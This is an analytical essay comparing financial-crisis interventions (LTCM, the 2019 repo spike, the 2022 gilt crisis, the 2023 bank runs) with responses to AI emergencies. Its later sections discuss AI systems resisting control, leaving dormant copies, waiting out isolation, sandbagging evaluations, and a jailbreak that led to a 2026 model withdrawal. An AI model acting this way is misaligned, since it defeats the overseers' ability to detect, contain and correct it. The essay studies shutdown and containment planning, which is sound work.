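The 2008 crisis and the euro crisis are famous partly because early measures failed to stop them, but officials have ended some other crises with help that was small, narrow or temporary. Four cases between 1998 and 2023 show how this can happen, though not how often, because a list of successes leaves out failures such as the rescue of Bear Stearns, which calmed markets for only a few months.

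### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. It bet that unusual gaps between interest rates would close. For example, if corporate bonds yielded much more than US Treasury bonds, it bought the corporate bonds and bet against the Treasuries. It earned more than 40 per cent in both 1995 and 1996.

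On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Frightened investors moved into the safest assets, and the price gaps between safer and riskier assets widened in many markets. By the end of August, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management's capital had fallen to $2.3 billion, while it held more than $125 billion of assets, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). A further fall of less than 2 per cent in the value of those assets would have wiped out the fund's remaining capital.

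LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties, the firms on the other side of its trades, could lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted. William McDonough (1998), president of the New York Fed, told Congress that these losses alone did not justify getting involved. He was more worried that dozens of firms would sell at once, hurting investors who had never dealt with LTCM, and that some markets might stop working for a day or more. The state of the markets mattered as much as the size of the fund. Alan Greenspan (1998), then the Fed's chair, said in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* that the same trouble might hardly have caused a ripple eighteen months earlier.

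On Sunday 20 September, officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited LTCM's offices and learned that its positions were much larger than other traders had imagined. Two days later, the New York Fed began bringing LTCM's main creditors together. On 23 September, the day LTCM might have defaulted, a separate group of investors offered to buy the fund's portfolio, but the deal fell through. That evening, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. Two other firms refused to join.

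The Fed provided no money, but the firms had good reasons to pay. They put in an average of about $260 million each and received a share of the fund in return. Some could have lost $300 million to $500 million if the fund had collapsed. But each firm would have preferred the others to pay. The Fed helped them act together, much as officials had done with South Korea's foreign lenders nine months earlier.

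Markets stayed tense after the deal. The Fed cut its main interest rate by a quarter of a point three times, on 29 September, 15 October (between scheduled meetings) and 17 November. The new owners sold off LTCM's positions gradually, and the American economy kept growing.

Greenspan admitted that even this indirect help created some moral hazard, since it probably reduced the losses of LTCM's original owners. They kept a tenth of the fund, partly because its creditors wanted the managers to stay and help unwind the trades. But he doubted that preventing a fire sale encouraged much recklessness, and he thought fear was a poor basis for deciding how much risk investors should take.

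### The American repo market, 2019

In September 2019, overnight loans suddenly became very expensive, although no large firm was close to failing. Companies paid their quarterly taxes just as investors paid for newly issued government debt. These payments drained more than $100 billion from banks' reserves at the Fed, which had already fallen by about half since 2014.

The average rate on overnight repo loans secured by Treasuries rose from 2.43 per cent on 16 September to 5.25 per cent the next day. Banks with spare reserves could have profited easily by lending them, but most kept them. If the shortage had lasted, firms that relied on overnight loans might have had to sell their Treasuries, and the Fed would have struggled to keep interest rates where it wanted them.

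On 17 September, the New York Fed offered up to $75 billion of overnight loans, and borrowers took about $53 billion. On each of the next two days, they asked for more than $75 billion. The Fed added two-week loans and raised the overnight limit to $100 billion, then to $120 billion in October and $150 billion for the end of the year. In October, it also began buying $60 billion of Treasury bills a month to rebuild banks' reserves.

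This is the clearest case of measured steps among the four. The Fed offered an amount, saw that borrowers wanted more, and supplied it. Delay did little damage because the Fed could enlarge its lending overnight, and the loans carried little risk because they were secured by Treasuries and government-backed mortgage securities.

The end of the year, when banks often hoard cash, passed calmly. But the Fed was still lending when the pandemic struck in March 2020, so nobody found out whether the market could function without its help. In 2021, the Fed turned this improvised help into a permanent backstop by setting up a facility for overnight loans.

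### British government bonds, 2022

On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold its bonds, known as gilts, and the yield on 30-year gilts rose from below 4 per cent to about 5 per cent within days. The rise started a run in a part of the pension industry little known to outsiders.

#### How the pension funds got into trouble

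A pension fund owes payments for decades ahead, and when interest rates fall, it needs more money today to cover them. It can protect itself by owning long-term gilts (UK government bonds), because their prices rise then. But many British pension funds also wanted to own shares and other investments, and didn't have enough money for both. So they used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to buy extra gilts or got the same effect with derivatives.

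Suppose an LDI fund has £30 from pension funds, borrows £60, and buys £90 of gilts, three times its own money. Long-term yields then rise by one percentage point, and the gilts lose 20 per cent of their value, falling to £72. The fund still owes £60, so it has only £12 of its own money left and holds gilts worth six times that.

To get its leverage back to three times, the fund needs another £12 from the pension funds. Otherwise it has to sell £36 of gilts, half of what it owns. Other LDI funds are selling too, so prices fall further and all of them need still more cash.

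The pension schemes behind this borrowing were mostly getting healthier, because higher yields also reduced the amount they needed to cover future pensions. They were solvent but short of cash, and an LDI fund could run out of money before its schemes sent more. The risk was greatest in pooled funds shared by many small schemes, whose trustees often needed days to move money. If a pooled fund failed, its lenders could take its gilts and sell them into a falling market.

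#### An open amount and a fixed end date

On 28 September, the Bank of England said it would buy long-term gilts "on whatever scale is necessary" to restore orderly markets. It would stop on 14 October, and at first it would buy no more than £5 billion a day. The Bank wanted to give LDI funds time to raise cash, not to hold down the government's borrowing costs. It was raising interest rates to fight inflation of about 10 per cent, so it needed investors to believe that the purchases were temporary.

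Thirty-year yields fell by about a percentage point that day, although the Bank bought only about £1 billion of gilts. In its first eight auctions, it offered to buy up to £40 billion and bought about £5 billion. On 10 October, it doubled the daily limit to £10 billion, and the next day it extended the purchases to gilts whose payments rise with inflation. Altogether, it could have bought £90 billion under its daily limits but bought only £19.3 billion.

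As the fixed end date approached, yields climbed back towards 5 per cent, and the pension industry asked the Bank to continue its bond purchases. On 11 October, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the funds they had three days left, and he kept to the date. The funds used the time to sell assets, collect money from pension schemes and reduce their borrowing.

The government also dealt with the cause of the panic. Prime Minister Liz Truss dismissed her finance minister on 14 October, and his successor reversed most of the tax cuts three days later. Yields then fell sharply. The Bank's purchases probably prevented a collapse in the first week, but they were not the only reason for the recovery. By January 2023, the Bank had sold all the gilts it had bought, at a profit.

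### American regional banks, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies, and more than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after. The FDIC closed the bank on 10 March without waiting for the end of the business day.

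On Sunday 12 March, regulators closed another lender, Signature Bank, and the government promised to protect every deposit at both banks. *The March 2023 Bank Interventions in Long-Run Context* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2023) puts the two banks' uninsured deposits at about $228 billion, or about 0.9 per cent of American GDP, and ranks the guarantee as the country's second-largest ever, after those of 2008.

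The Fed also announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which would lend to any eligible bank for up to a year against Treasuries and similar bonds. Unusually, it valued the bonds at face value. A government bond that will pay $100 in ten years might sell for $85 today. The Fed would lend somewhat less than $85 against it under Bagehot's rule, but $100 under the new programme. If the bank failed and the bond didn't cover the loan, the Fed would have to recover the rest from the bank's other assets or from $25 billion that the Treasury had set aside.

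The weekend's measures did not stop every run. On 16 March, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic Bank, whose customers were leaving. First Republic lost about $100 billion of its other deposits that quarter and failed on 1 May, when JPMorgan bought most of it. The wider run then faded, and the United States avoided a recession. The FDIC initially estimated that the three failures would cost its insurance fund about $35 billion.

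#### Why each side can claim the case

Supporters of measured steps can say that the government formally guaranteed all deposits at only two banks. Uninsured deposits at large regional banks totaled about $1.8 trillion in 2019, so a guarantee for all of them would have been several times larger. The government also put no capital into banks and did not ask Congress for new powers.

Supporters of overwhelming force see the weekend as evidence of how quickly officials can act when they have the tools. Within three days of the run on SVB, officials had set aside the deposit insurance limit and opened a new lending programme to thousands of banks, on terms that Bagehot would have refused. Metrick and Schmelzing counted $297 billion of additional Fed lending by 23 March, or 1.17 per cent of GDP.

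Economists who want governments to deal with losses first can cite officials' closure of SVB and Signature. The banks' shareholders lost their entire investment, and the deposit insurer covered the remaining losses. The Fed's programme fits this view less well, because it let other banks borrow as if their bonds had not lost value. But those bonds would pay in full if held to maturity, which nobody could say of subprime mortgages in 2008.

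#### Was it a systemic crisis?

Metrick and Schmelzing finished their study on 24 March 2023, while the run was still going on. They found 57 earlier crises in which governments had both guaranteed deposits and made emergency loans. Standard histories class 45 of those, or 79 per cent, as systemic, compared with 52 per cent of all the crises in the study's data. Metrick and Schmelzing concluded that the United States was probably already in a systemic crisis.

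Whether they were right depends on how a systemic crisis is defined. SVB, Signature and First Republic were three of the four largest bank failures in American history up to then, but the economy avoided the deep slump that usually follows a systemic crisis. The comparison is also partly circular, because some standard histories use large interventions as evidence that a crisis was systemic. Severe crises also lead to larger responses, so the 79 per cent figure doesn't show that this combination works badly.

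### What made limited action possible

In all four cases, officials quickly learned who was being forced to sell or likely to withdraw, and why. The New York Fed inspected LTCM's trades, and LDI managers told the Bank of England that their funds were running out of cash. In 2008, by contrast, nobody could tell which firms held the worst mortgage losses.

Officials could target their help because they understood what was causing each crisis. The Bank of England bought the kinds of gilts that LDI funds were selling, and the Fed supplied the reserves that banks were hoarding. These narrow measures would have been much less useful if officials had misunderstood the problem.

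These central banks could also do more without waiting for a legislature. In all four episodes, the debts were in a currency that the central bank could create, unlike the debts in Mexico and Korea.

#### Did an unspoken backstop do the work?

Supporters of overwhelming force can therefore argue that these limited steps worked because investors expected a much larger rescue if the steps failed. The table shows what officials offered and what they left open.

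| Episode | Public support offered | Amount used | What officials left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | None | None | Further interest-rate cuts |
| Repo market, 2019 | Nearly $500 billion of loans over the year-end | About $256 billion at the year-end | Larger or longer lending |
| Gilts, 2022 | Up to £90 billion of purchases | £19.3 billion | The total amount, until 14 October |
| US banks, 2023 | All deposits at two banks, and loans to any eligible bank | About $168 billion of loans under the new programme at its peak, in early 2024 | Protection for deposits at other banks |

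The gilt purchases fit this explanation best. The Bank of England could hardly have moved yields by a percentage point just by buying £1 billion of gilts in a market worth about £2 trillion. Investors must have been responding mostly to what it might buy later, and yields rose again when the promise was about to expire.

The evidence from 1998 is weaker. McDonough insisted that nobody had offered or discussed government guarantees, "actual or implied". But Furfine (2002), in *The costs and benefits of moral suasion*, found that large banks that took no part in the rescue could borrow more cheaply afterwards. Lenders may have become more confident that the government would protect large banks, or they may have been relieved that LTCM's positions would not flood the market.

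Craig Furfine, then an economist at the Chicago Fed, also looked at the banks that rescued LTCM. Their unsecured borrowing fell at the height of the crisis, apparently because they wanted to borrow less, not because lenders turned them away. Lenders therefore don't seem to have expected LTCM to bankrupt its main creditors, which makes simple relief about those banks a less convincing explanation. The rescue may still have been necessary, since McDonough was mainly worried that markets would stop working.

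In the repo market, banks and dealers needed cash, and the Fed supplied a great deal of it. A promise might have persuaded some banks to lend their spare reserves, but the demand for the Fed's loans suggests a promise alone would not have been enough.

In March 2023, the government gave mixed signals about a wider guarantee. On 21 March, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that officials could protect depositors at smaller banks if runs there threatened to spread. The next day, she told senators that she had not considered insuring all deposits. Some depositors probably expected protection, but the withdrawals from First Republic show that many didn't count on it.

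In some of these cases, particularly gilts, limited action probably worked partly because investors expected more support if it was needed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Fed could also create dollars in March 2008, and its help for Bear Stearns did not prevent the later panic. But these cases offer little reassurance to an authority with no larger tools, because nobody would expect it to follow a small step with a bigger one.

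### Why success rates can mislead

Comparing how often each approach worked across many crises could make limited action look more effective than it is, because small crises attract small responses. Suppose there have been 100 mild scares and 100 severe crises. Officials can usually tell them apart, so they mostly use limited steps in the mild cases and overwhelming force in the severe ones.

| | Successes in mild scares | Successes in severe crises | Total successes |
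|---|---|---|---|
| Limited steps | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 85 of 100 |
| Overwhelming force | 10 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 73 of 100 |

In this made-up example, force works more often than limited steps in both kinds of crisis. Limited steps have the better overall record because officials mostly used them in easy cases. Even so, the drawbacks of force could outweigh its benefits in a mild scare.

Historical records can create the opposite bias, because people write books about crises that got out of control and forget scares that ended within a week. If historians miss every mild scare that officials stopped, the record loses 81 of the limited steps' successes. Limited steps then seem to have worked in only 4 of 19 cases, while force seems to have worked in 63 of 90. Officials who learned their trade in famous disasters may therefore underestimate limited action, even if they remember those disasters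 accurately.

#### Eight centuries of interventions

In *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (2021), Andrew Metrick of Yale and Paul Schmelzing of Boston College tried to recover some of the forgotten cases. They combined four standard lists of banking crises, for a total of 456, then searched historical records for times when governments had stepped in to steady banks but none of the lists recorded a crisis. They found another 455 episodes, which they call "candidate crises". Their database covers 1,946 interventions, most of them since the thirteenth century and the earliest in Rome in AD 33.

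Emergency loans were the most common intervention in both the recognised and the candidate crises. Governments mostly made them available to many banks at once in the recognised crises, and mostly lent to particular banks in the candidate crises. We would expect this pattern if officials match their response to the size of the problem.

Metrick and Schmelzing also compared the economic damage. For each crisis, they extended the country's growth trend from the previous fifteen years and added up how far GDP per person fell short of it over the next five. The average shortfall was 12.7 per cent of a year's GDP after recognised crises and 4.3 per cent after candidate crises. After ordinary years, GDP per person exceeded the trend by a total of 4.9 per cent.

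The smaller losses don't show that limited help worked better. Some candidate crises may have been minor ones missing from the standard lists, or may not have been crises at all. In others, the government may have prevented a disaster. Metrick and Schmelzing say they can't simply test which interventions reduce losses, because the severity of a crisis affects how governments respond.

Some of the forgotten cases were large interventions. Metrick and Schmelzing's database stops in 2019, but they expect to class the rescues of 2020 and 2021 as candidate crises in more than a hundred countries. Governments intervened on an enormous scale in those years, and no recognised banking crisis followed. A crisis missing from the history books may therefore be a success for overwhelming force as well as for measured steps.

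#### Rescues of single institutions

In *Survey of Ad Hoc Capital Injections*, Rhee, Hoffner and colleagues at Yale (2024) examined 23 cases in which a government put capital into one institution or a small group. They report that more than half of the capital programmes of the past fifty years were of this targeted kind, so helping a single bank is a normal part of crisis fighting. But we can't tell from these cases what would have happened if the government had let the banks fail or had helped the whole system.

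*Ad hoc emergency liquidity assistance in the 21st century*, by Kelly, Arnold and colleagues, surveys 22 cases in which authorities lent to one institution they considered important to the whole system. The loans alone never ended the run, and every institution eventually needed something more, such as new capital, a guarantee or a merger. In several cases, customers kept leaving even though the authorities had lent enough to cover every possible short-term withdrawal.

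Kelly and colleagues conclude that a special government loan to a weak bank mainly buys time. They think the loan should be generous and any punishment for shareholders or managers should come later, because high interest charges can drain the bank and speed up a run. Authorities that began with harsh terms often had to soften them. However, governments usually make these loans only after ordinary central bank lending has proved inadequate, so the survey leaves out banks that borrowed in the ordinary way and recovered.

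In March 2023, the Swiss central bank offered Credit Suisse up to 50 billion francs, but customers were already leaving and the offer was not enough. Three days later, the authorities had to arrange the bank's sale to its rival UBS, with up to 200 billion francs of central bank loans in total, about a quarter of Switzerland's GDP. They also wiped out some of Credit Suisse's bondholders and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on its assets.

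Temporary cash was enough in the repo and gilt markets partly because the assets there were mostly sound government bonds. LTCM and SVB had lost too much for temporary cash to rescue them, so LTCM's creditors had to provide new capital, and the FDIC had to close SVB.

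## What the financial record implies for AI emergencies

A central bank usually fights a panic by supplying cash or promising to, whereas officials in an AI emergency would mostly have to restrict or shut down AI systems. They could limit who may use a model, have its developer withdraw it, or isolate the computers it runs on. Or they could order a decisive halt, stopping many systems at once, perhaps by shutting down data centres or parts of the internet. They would still have to weigh the damage a large step does against the chance that a small one fails and wastes time.

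### What planners propose

Gruetzemacher's framework covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the cases where regaining control is costly but possible into two kinds. In accidental cases, many systems interact too quickly for anyone to supervise, or one failure leads to others, without any system working against people. In adversarial cases, an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

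The framework recommends circuit breakers for accidents. Engineers set these up in advance to halt activity automatically and allow a quick reset. Gruetzemacher compares them to the American rule that stops share trading after a steep fall, and compares a fast cascade among AI systems to a flash crash, when prices collapse within minutes. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

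Against an adversary, the framework recommends escalating in steps. Each step needs approval from a higher level of authority and stays in place until officials verify that the threat is gone. The measures fall into three classes.

| Class | Against a system that resists control | Against an accidental cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches, compulsory human checks |
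| 1 | Shutting down parts of the network, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, separating parts of national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

Officials should move up to the next class of measures when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage those measures would do. If closing a group of data centres would cost $5 billion, for example, they would close it once the damage from the incident reached about $5 billion. This rule is sensible if officials count the damage they expect. If they count only the damage so far, they will act too late whenever it grows quickly. The small size of the first subprime losses misled people in a similar way in 2007.

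Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Instead, a person should decide whether to act, based on very strong evidence. But according to the framework, such evidence may not arrive quickly.

Officials have to remove the threat before relaxing containment, or the danger returns to roughly its earlier level. After an accident, it may be enough to switch off whatever let the systems coordinate and restart them in a limited "safe mode". But a hostile system might have left dormant copies elsewhere and could return when officials restore the network. Similarly, some economists want governments to deal with bank losses first, because a guarantee that leaves the losses in place only postpones the problem. The parallel with bank losses is an inference, while the comparison with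 trading halts comes from Gruetzemacher.

#### Slowing agents down before stopping them

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, considers AI agents that trade services with one another. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The researchers think a large group of agents might develop abilities that none of its members has. They propose keeping the agents in a controlled market, with automatic limits that tighten in stages.

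The limits could take effect if transactions rose suddenly or if one group captured an unusual share of resources. The mildest response would slow particular agents or charge them more per transaction. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Analysts would then find out what had happened, and the market would reopen once they had dealt with any danger.

Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has delegated to others, so the market must track those tasks too. Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way to resume work if the halt was a mistake. They take several of these ideas from finance, including a tiny transaction tax to discourage the rapid trading that can cause flash crashes.

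#### Buffers and off switches

After 2008, international rules known as Basel III made banks with riskier assets hold more capital. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes something similar for the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. One measure estimates how much harm a model could do:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. Suppose a model has a training compute of 100 and an autonomy of 0.8. In a closed test with a reach of 0.05, it scores 4. If the company connects the model to its everyday tools, which raises the model's reach to 0.5, it scores 40, although the model hasn't changed. A higher score, or poor results on tests of whether the model behaves safely under pressure, would lead to tighter isolation,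 slower deployment and more independent audits.

Mehta would also tighten the requirements when AI capabilities are improving quickly across the industry, as bank regulators can when credit is booming. Specialist groups would prepare their responses in advance, because finding a danger doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. The comparison with bank capital is limited, though, because audits and isolation only make harm less likely or less widespread, whereas capital absorbs a loss after it happens.

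A decisive halt to dangerous AI activities also needs preparation. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments would need to know where advanced AI chips are and be able to monitor or switch off the data centres that use them. Governments could already inspect data centres and track chip shipments, but nobody has a working prototype of reliable location tracking built into the chips. Most of the plans for a halt that Barnett and colleagues examined depend on some technology that isn't ready. They also want any halt to be reversible once the systems are shown to be safe.

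### The June 2026 withdrawal

The United States has already forced a company to withdraw advanced AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both versions from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

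#### Why the government acted

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

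The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could help make a cyber weapon work. He said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and the method worked only for a narrow task. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

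On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Users still face some disruption because the filter also wrongly blocks more harmless programming requests.

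#### What it cost

Anthropic said it had offered the withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available, which must have limited the disruption. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. The measure was meant to improve cybersecurity, but it took away a tool these governments were using for that purpose.

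*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by a forecaster at FutureSearch, estimated the order's effect on Anthropic. The estimated chance that the company would go public by late May 2027 fell from about 88 to 78 per cent. A pessimistic estimate of its value soon after going public fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the order ended. The central estimates hardly changed, and Anthropic priced its shares that November. These figures are one forecaster's judgement and leave out losses to customers.

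The damage to trust is harder to measure. An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to buying American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

#### How much it tells us

The case shows that a government can cut off everyone's access to a leading model within hours, and that a company can restore access within weeks. It doesn't show how to handle loss of control, because the danger came from people who might misuse the model, and the model wasn't resisting anyone. We also can't tell whether the order prevented any attacks.

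The order isn't a clear example of overwhelming force either. It was drastic for Anthropic but left similar abilities available elsewhere. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) gives this as a reason the order was hard to sustain. If Sacks is right, the order was also a second step, after a milder request had failed.

A closer financial comparison is the government's treatment of individual firms in 2008, when investors couldn't tell why it had saved one and not another. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly calls the June decision arbitrary because officials had no agreed tests or thresholds for when a model is too dangerous. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done "no preparatory work", PYMNTS reported.

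### How far an AI emergency resembles a bank run

The planners compare AI safeguards with trading halts, transaction taxes and bank capital rules. The table's comparison with bank runs and central bank pledges is an inference from the financial cases, and it fits some AI emergencies much better than others.

| Question | Bank run | AI agents setting one another off | AI system resisting control |
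|---|---|---|---|
| Do beliefs that a promise can change drive the danger? | Largely | Sometimes | No |
| Does the authority have an unlimited resource? | Yes, if the debts are in a currency it can create | No, but it may control the market the agents use | No |
| Is unused force nearly free? | Often | Nearly, if false alarms are rare | No, because an unused off switch leaves the system running |
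| Can officials reverse the measure? | Loans more easily than guarantees | Usually | Not safely until they have removed the threat |
| Can they see whether it works? | Mostly, from withdrawals and prices | Mostly, from the agents' activity | Perhaps not |
| Does the threat adapt? | Lenders react, but few want the bank to fail | Agents react, usually without a common aim | Yes, deliberately |
| Does legal authority exist beforehand? | For some tools | Market operators could write it into their rules | Unclear in the United States |

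#### Promises and threats

Suppose several companies' AI agents start hoarding computing time because each expects the others to do so. Cloud providers might end the shortage by promising enough for everyone, if they have the capacity and the agents can take the promise into account. This is the closest AI equivalent of the hypothetical bank and its 100 depositors. But if two agents keep raising their bids because each is programmed to beat the other, reassurance won't help, and somebody has to slow them down or disconnect them.

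Draghi's pledge worked by reassuring investors who wanted to keep their bonds if they thought the bonds were safe. A promise to spend whatever it takes gives an AI system that is trying to escape control no reason to stop, because the system is pursuing something its operators are trying to prevent.

Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system may be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expects people to carry out a threatened shutdown and survive the consequences. But the threat could also encourage the system to hide, or to act before the shutdown comes. Gruetzemacher also warns that a system may take large risks if it expects its developers to replace it.

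#### No unlimited supply of control

The ECB could create as many euros as it needed to buy bonds, but no government can give itself control over computers that it cannot find or that another country refuses to switch off. A government in that position resembles Mexico and South Korea, which needed dollars they couldn't print. Gruetzemacher warns that a capable system might have spread to ordinary consumer devices, and that no country could contain a widely distributed system without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

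The June order had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Anthropic says other models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which a Chinese company makes. The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but it couldn't order every alternative withdrawn.

Overwhelming force in a financial crisis also costs little if a promise of money ends the run before anyone needs it. An AI halt usually has to take effect to be useful, and it causes losses immediately. The main exception is that the power to order a halt can influence AI developers even when it isn't used against them. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the government's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De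 Facto Licensing System* suggests that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. If so, the government's power influenced a second company without another order. However, a government could use the same power to favour friendly companies or punish critics.

#### Knowing when to stop

Officials can often tell whether a bank run is slowing by counting withdrawals. They could also count transactions among AI agents, and halting a market gives them time to look for the cause. But if a hostile system goes quiet, the measure might have worked or the system might be waiting. Tests may not show which, because, as Mehta notes, researchers have found that advanced models can deliberately do badly on evaluations they recognise.

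Measures against a hostile AI system are harder to reverse safely than measures in a financial crisis. The Bank of England could announce the last day of its gilt purchases because it knew which funds needed cash and could watch them raise it. If officials set an end date for isolating a hostile system, the system may wait until then. Isolation should therefore end only when there is evidence that the threat is gone, even though this makes its cost much harder to predict.

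#### Legal authority

American officials say they lacked the authority to rescue Lehman. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department acted before it was clear how far its authority extended. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on a kind of letter that can impose export controls on a company immediately, without the usual public consultation. Export-control law fits the export of a model's weights, the numbers that let somebody run a copy. It fits less well when foreigners use a model that stays on American computers, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the fit strained. Anthropic complied, so the order took effect long before any court could have settled whether the department had the authority to issue it.

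Anthropic itself wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. These proposals resemble Geithner's argument that lawmakers should set the terms before a crisis, though that link is also an inference.

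The government finished a framework for testing new models in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

### Applying the decision formula

The formula for choosing between force and a measured first step also works for halts. Immediate force is better when D > [(1 − r)F − m]/r. Here D is the damage that delay adds, m and F are the losses caused by the measured step and by force, and r is the chance that the measured step isn't enough. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

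#### A runaway interaction among agents

Suppose AI agents that buy and sell goods for thousands of companies start reacting to one another's orders. Slowing the agents down does 1 unit of damage, and pausing the whole market does 20. There is a 30 per cent chance that slowing them won't be enough and the operator will have to pause the market anyway. Pausing immediately is better if the delay in that case would add more than about 43 units of damage.

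If the interaction causes damage of 10 a minute, starting with the slowdown is worthwhile only if the operator can tell within about four minutes whether it works. With an automatic check that takes one minute, starting small leads to an average loss of 10 instead of 20. If a person needs fifteen minutes to check, the average loss rises to 52. Automation can therefore strengthen the case for measured steps, because the operator finds out sooner whether a small step has failed.

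False alarms further strengthen the case for trying the small step first. If only one alarm in ten is real, the chance that the small step proves insufficient falls from 30 to 3 per cent. An immediate pause is then justified only if the delay would add more than about 613 in damage. At 10 a minute, that takes about an hour. But runaway interactions often speed up. If the damage is 10 in the first minute and doubles every minute, the total passes 613 in just under six minutes.

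So a circuit breaker for agents should probably respond in stages, with very little time between them. Tomašev and colleagues also propose a tiered design. The Fed lent in stages in the repo market in 2019, though it had days to enlarge its offer.

#### A system that resists control

Suppose an alarm suggests that an AI system has escaped its operators. Isolating one data centre costs 10, and shutting down every large data centre in the region costs 1,000. If the alarm is real, there is a 50 per cent chance that the system has already spread beyond the first data centre, so isolating that centre won't be enough. If it has spread, an immediate regional shutdown would fail 10 per cent of the time, and a later one 30 per cent, because the system would have had longer to spread.

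Waiting therefore raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points if the first step isn't enough. The table compares the average loss from each choice, including the chance of disaster.

| | Isolate one data centre first | Shut down the region now |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm certainly real, disaster costs 10,000 | 2,010 | 1,500 |
| One alarm in ten real, disaster costs 10,000 | 210 | 1,050 |
| Alarm certainly real, disaster costs 1,000,000 | 150,510 | 51,000 |
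| One alarm in ten real, disaster costs 1,000,000 | 15,060 | 6,000 |

The better choice depends on how reliable the alarm is for the smaller disaster, but an immediate shutdown is better for the larger one even though nine in ten alarms are false. If the possible loss includes human extinction, analysts can easily assign it a value so large that every alarm seems to justify a shutdown.

The danger of the shutdown itself matters most here. When only one alarm in ten is real, acting immediately lowers the chance of disaster from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent, so isolating the data centre first is safer if the shutdown has more than about a 1 per cent chance of causing an equally bad disaster. Closing some data centres might be safe enough to do immediately. Shutting down the power supply would almost certainly be a catastrophe, so it could be justified only if officials were very confident that something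 even worse was about to happen.

The cost of force also depends on how long it lasts. If a regional shutdown costs 100 a day, the figure of 1,000 assumes that officials can verify within ten days that the system is gone. If verification takes a hundred days, the cost rises to 10,000. With a reliable alarm, the disaster would have to cost more than 49,900 to justify an immediate shutdown, instead of 4,900. Better ways to confirm that a threat is gone would therefore make early force easier to justify and recovery safer.

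### Irreversible harm, false alarms and trust

The best argument for early force is that some failures may be irreversible. After 2008, governments could still repair banks, even at great cost. If a capable AI system spread beyond anyone's reach, or people could no longer switch it off, a larger effort later might not help. Barnett and colleagues warn that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible.

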